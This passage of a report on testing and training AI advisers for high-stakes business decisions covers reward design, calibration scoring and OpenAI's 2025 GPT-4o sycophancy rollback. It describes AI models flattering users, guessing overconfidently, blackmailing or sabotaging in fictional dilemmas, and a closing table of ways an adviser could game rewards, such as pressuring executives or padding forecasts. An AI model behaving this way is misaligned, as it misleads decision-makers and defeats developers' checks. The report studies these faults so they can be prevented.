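The table lists the minimum a company should do before relying on an adviser for decisions it can't easily undo. The limits are matters of judgement, and a company could relax them for decisions that are easy to reverse.

| Test | Minimum size | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 files, each with one decisive fact | The answer omits the fact in more than 5 files |
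| Pairs with an irrelevant change | 100 pairs for each of the four changes | More than 10 unjustified reversals for any change |
| Pairs with a decisive change | 100 pairs | The recommendation stays the same in more than 10 |
| Flawed premises | 50 flawed prompts, each with a sound twin | The adviser accepts more than 5 flawed premises or objects to more than 5 sound ones |
| Stated confidence | 160 forecasts that resolve within a year | The Brier score is no lower than that of always giving the average success rate |
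| Trial with managers | About 300 managers, some of whom receive planted errors | At the expected error rate, managers decide no better with the adviser than without it |
| Real decisions | Every recommendation, including rejected options, with forecasts and indicators fixed in advance | Of the first 20 events that it calls 70% likely, fewer than half happen |

A well-calibrated adviser would fail the last test about 2% of the time if the 20 events are independent. Forecasts about the same distributor usually aren't independent, so the 20 forecasts should come from different decisions.

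If managers do better with the adviser than without it but worse than the adviser alone, the company should change how the adviser presents its advice before looking for a better model. Few companies could recruit 300 managers by themselves, so it would make sense for several to share a trial or for the developer to pay for one. The text and paired-prompt tests are cheap enough to repeat whenever the developer replaces the model. A newer model may not be a better adviser, as the battery simulation showed.

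## Training an adviser

If an adviser fails its tests because it agrees with whoever is asking or sounds surer than it should, its training is probably part of the reason. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a text-predicting model into ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This second stage, reinforcement learning, produces whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the developer never intended.

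### How user ratings reward agreement

Users' ratings are an obvious choice of reward, but people like it when others agree with them. Okumura summarizes a 2024 paper in which Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several leading models. They suggested that ratings partly caused this, because people tended to rate answers that matched their expectations above accurate ones.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

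To see how an extra reward could do this, suppose a model in training writes two answers about the Polish distributor. The honest one scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user ratings, and the agreeable one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main reward counts, training favours the honest answer. If ratings make up half of the total, both answers score 0.7, and if ratings count for more than half, training favours the agreeable one.

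OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. The users who tried the update liked it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' judgment, and had to start withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. OpenAI had trained and checked the model using much the same measure, whether users were pleased, so the check was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the training.

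### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers can avoid relying on people's tastes by rewarding correct answers, but this encourages overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". However unsure a model is, guessing on such a test can raise its score but never lower it. The paper reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found that nine used this kind of grading.

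OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count. If each correct answer earned a point and each mistake lost one, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model would score −4.

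The paper's remedy is to tell the model how confident it needs to be before it answers. If that target is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects

score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. A target of 50% makes a mistake cost 1 point, and a target of 90% makes it cost 9. (For a target of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

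The paper says penalties should ideally reflect the harm a mistake would do, but that this is impractical because harm varies so much between uses. It is more practical for an adviser when the case file contains the stakes. In the market-entry example, success gains €50 million and failure loses €30 million, so the penalty for a mistake should be 30/50 = 0.6 points. That corresponds to a target of 37.5%, the break-even probability.

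Right-or-wrong grading would particularly harm an adviser on market entry. Suppose the grader marks "enter" as right if entry would have succeeded and "stay out" as right if it would have failed. If entry has a 45% chance of success, the adviser scores best by saying "stay out", which will be right 55% of the time, even though entering is worth €6 million on average. Recommending the pilot, which is the best option, would get no credit.

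### Rewarding honest probabilities

A developer can also have the model state its confidence and score that statement. The Brier score is well suited to this because honesty minimizes it. Suppose the true chance of success is *p* and the adviser states *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the venture succeeds and *q*² if it fails, so on average

expected penalty = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

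The number the adviser states doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. If the true chance is 45%, the average penalty is 0.25 for saying "45%" and 0.45 for saying "90%".

This penalty can't be the whole reward, because a model could avoid it by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that larger models trained only for calibration may do exactly that. Their own method subtracts the penalty from an ordinary reward for being right:

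reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − Brier penalty

A model that states its confidence honestly then earns *p*² on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence can still favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit for confident forecasts that turn out wrong, an honest 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average, less than the deliberately wrong one.

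Damani and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0.37 means 37 percentage points.

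| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37 and got 37% of its answers wrong, so it must have reported close to 100% confidence nearly every time. The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions, with little or no loss of accuracy.

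The results on other questions are more relevant to an adviser but less impressive. A gap of 21 percentage points is still large, even though it is less than half of what ordinary training produced. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

The model was well calibrated but still not very good at spotting its own mistakes. If it answered two similar questions, one correctly and one incorrectly, it would state higher confidence in the correct answer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

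### Rewarding what the reader does

A calibrated number helps only if the reader understands what it refers to, and much of an adviser's answer is prose. In 2024, Band and colleagues proposed a method called linguistic calibration. The model writes an answer, a reader (usually another model) uses it to make forecasts, and the score of those forecasts determines the writer's reward. Damani and colleagues mention a related method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, in which the writer's reward depends on how much confidence a listener infers from its answer.

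Suppose an adviser believes that a purchase has a 60% chance of paying off and writes that success is "likely". If the reader takes this to mean 80%, the expected penalty (the squared error of the reader's forecast) is 0.28. If the adviser writes "60%" and the reader adopts it, the penalty falls to 0.24. Training on this penalty would therefore push the adviser towards wording that readers interpret correctly. It should also discourage blanket disclaimers, which don't help a reader forecast anything.

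The main difficulty is that the adviser learns to write for the reader it had in training. If that reader discounts advice, exaggeration is rewarded, so a developer could unintentionally train the adviser to misstate its own estimate. Scoring the adviser's stated probability as well as the reader's forecast would discourage this, as would training with many readers who react differently.

Simulated readers may also be more careful than real ones. In the puzzle experiment, people who saw GPT-4.1's choices accepted right and wrong ones about equally often. If a simulated reader checks every claim against the file, the adviser will never learn to write for a director who doesn't check them.

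### Rating advice after its consequences

Ratings might be more useful if users gave them later. OpenAI said in its first statement about the GPT-4o update that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An executive can't tell within a minute of reading a recommendation whether it was good, so she mostly rates how it sounds.

Waiting several years for each rating isn't practical, so Liang and colleagues proposed hindsight simulation in 2025. A model simulates what happens after someone follows the advice, and the rater reads the simulated outcome before scoring the advice. An answer that praises the distributor's strategic fit might get a high rating without the simulation and a much lower one after the rater reads that the larger hospital group left and the company lost €12 million.

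A single simulated future can mislead the rater, though. If there is a 45% chance that both hospital groups stay, bad advice to buy at €40 million will look good in 45% of simulations. Raters should therefore see several futures, sampled in proportion to their probability, including what happens if the company doesn't buy.

The simulation also can't reveal a problem that the simulator has missed. If neither the adviser nor the simulator accounts for the fact that the hospital group can leave when the distributor changes hands, the group will stay in every simulated future and the rater will reward advice that omits this risk. Simulation is better at exposing faults of style, such as flattery and false certainty, than gaps in knowledge. A developer can reduce those gaps by writing the relevant facts into the simulation beforehand and revealing them to the adviser only if it looks for them.

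### Training on reasons

Every method so far rewards particular behaviour. A developer can instead teach a model why some behaviour is better, hoping it will apply the reasons to cases nobody wrote down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach their goals by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

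The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well, but this only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. The training was much more effective when those answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, reducing misbehaviour to about 3%.

In a different set of training examples, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma they faced, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each draft answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution; without it, misbehaviour was 19%.

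A developer could apply the same approach to business advice. The training text would show the adviser that it should mention the hospital contracts, and would explain that the recommendation depends on them and that the board can't correct for something it doesn't know. An adviser that learned this reason might, in other cases, mention dependence on a single supplier or an expiring patent. But Kutasov and colleagues measured whether models behaved well, not whether people made better decisions with the models' advice. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward, so training on reasons can't replace designing the reward well.

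Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits one of Kutasov and colleagues' findings, that training directly on test-like dilemmas improved the test scores without a similar improvement on separate audits.

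*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more grounds for optimism. In the study, AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each.

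These results conflict less than they seem to, because all ten faults have public tests that an agent can run repeatedly while it improves its method. Chen and colleagues name sycophancy as one such fault. Overconfidence about acquisitions has no such test, so Lindsey's warning seems the better guide there. Developers should assume that training has fixed a fault only if they have tested for it, including on cases quite unlike the training examples.

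### Training or instructions

A company that uses an AI adviser usually can't retrain it but can change its instructions, which is also faster. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on a Sunday night to limit the model's sycophancy. It began fully restoring the older model on Monday, which took about a day.

How well instructions work seems to depend on whether the model already has the ability they call for. Okumura restored most of the missing caution about causes with one follow-up sentence, and argues that a change of prompt may be enough when a model has only suppressed an ability, but that a model that has lost it needs more training. Damani and colleagues found that asking a model to analyse its uncertainty cut its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model could write about uncertainty when asked, but it hadn't learned how the uncertainty it described related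 to its mistakes.

It is worth it for a company to add a second pass that audits each draft for omissions, such as missing support for a causal claim or an unstated assumption. This pass probably won't make the adviser's probabilities much more accurate. If the adviser says 80% and similar claims have come true 60% of the time, the company would do better to keep a record of those outcomes and correct the adviser's number on its own.

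A developer can combine the two approaches by using instructions to produce training examples. The adviser drafts a recommendation, a second pass checks it, and the adviser rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answer without showing it the checking instructions, so that it learns to give the better answer on its first attempt. Kutasov and colleagues used a very similar method for their ethical advice. The training examples should include drafts that were already sound, or the model may learn to find fault with every piece of evidence.

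Training doesn't remove the need for a second pass. Developers also shouldn't rely too heavily on the model's written reasoning to check whether training worked. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an adviser could write a careful paragraph about the hospital contracts after reaching its recommendation in some other way. Testing the adviser on paired files, one with the contract problem and one without, is a better check.

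### Why strategic advice is hard to train for

Damani and colleagues had 20,000 questions that software could grade immediately. Strategic decisions don't provide comparable training data, because there are few of them and their results come years later and are affected by luck.

Luck matters because a scoring rule rewards honesty only on average. Suppose 60% of some type of purchase succeed. An honest adviser says 60% each time, and an overconfident one says 90%. When a purchase succeeds, the overconfident adviser gets the smaller penalty (0.01 compared with 0.16), so it does better in 60% of cases. It takes about 30 purchases before the honest adviser has a 95% chance of having the lower total penalty. If the overconfident adviser says 70% instead of 90%, it takes about 260.

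A developer could pool deals from many companies, but by the time enough results arrive, the model will be long out of date. The obvious alternative is to train on questions that resolve quickly, such as whether a customer will renew, and hope that the calibration carries over. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that some of it does. But their other questions were still short ones with definite answers, so the remaining error might be larger for an acquisition. (Their model was also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might do better.)

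An error of that size can reverse a decision. If an adviser gives a purchase an 80% chance of success and its estimates run 21 points too high, the true chance is 59%. The purchase is still worth making if it breaks even at 55%, but not if it breaks even at 75%.

The best way to find out whether an adviser stays calibrated on new types of decision is to leave one type out of training. A developer might train on market entries, supplier contracts and site closures, then test on acquisitions. If the adviser is well calibrated on acquisitions, there is some chance it will be on decisions that nobody anticipated. If it isn't, it should keep its estimates closer to the general success rate for deals of that type and tell the executive that it has done so.

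Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organizations use the same AI system, its weaknesses can cause widespread failures. For example, if a popular model learned in training to overrate acquisitions, many unconnected companies could overpay for them in the same year.

### A training example and how to game it

Because real outcomes are scarce, much of the training would have to use invented cases. Suppose software generates thousands of files like the distributor's. In the distributor's file, a clause on page 40 of a contract lets the larger hospital group leave if the distributor changes hands, the chance that both groups stay is 45%, and the chief executive writes that she hopes to buy. The adviser reads the file, makes a recommendation and gives probabilities for three events. A second model then plays the chief executive, reads the answer and decides.

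As before, buying at €40 million loses €2.1 million on average, the €30 million offer with a conditional €10 million gains €3.4 million, and walking away gains nothing. The developer can reward the adviser with these averages instead of a single lucky or unlucky result, which is a real advantage over training on actual deals. (The case assumes that the seller would accept either offer.)

The complete reward could combine five terms:

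| Term | What earns a reward | How the adviser could game it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The simulated executive picks an option with a high average gain | Flatter or frighten her into it | Score a version of the answer rewritten in plain prose |
| Forecasts | Stated probabilities have a low Brier penalty | Forecast events that are almost certain | Choose the events in advance |
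| Decisive fact | The answer mentions the contract clause | List every clause in the file | Count only the first three facts |
| Steadiness | The estimate is the same whatever she hopes for | Ignore everything she says | Include cases where she supplies real evidence |
| Hindsight | Raters approve after seeing simulated futures | Always advise against acting, since missed gains are easy to overlook | Show the futures of the rejected options too |

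The forecasts would be very easy to game if the adviser could add near-certain events. An honest 45% forecast for the hospital groups receives an average penalty of 0.25. Adding nine events that are each 99% certain would lower the adviser's average penalty to about 0.03, and the executive would learn nothing more.

Manipulation is harder to prevent. The decision term gives the same reward whether the simulated executive chose the better offer because of the contract clause or because the adviser praised her judgement. Rewriting the answer in plain prose removes the praise, but not an exaggerated loss or a one-sided choice of facts. The developer could therefore give some of the simulated executives a private fact that makes the advice wrong, such as a signed promise from the hospital group to stay. An adviser that pressures everyone would then lose reward whenever it talked one of these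 executives out of a good purchase.

The terms of the reward can also interfere with one another. An adviser that says "50%" in every case is perfectly steady, and if the reward gives steadiness too much weight, training will favour that adviser over one that reads the contracts. OpenAI's experience suggests testing the combined reward, because each of its changes had looked fine on its own.

The developer has to keep at least one test out of the reward, and the trial with real managers is the best candidate. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until managers in the trial do well, the adviser may have learned only what works with those managers and cases. Each new version therefore needs a trial with managers and cases the developer hasn't used before.
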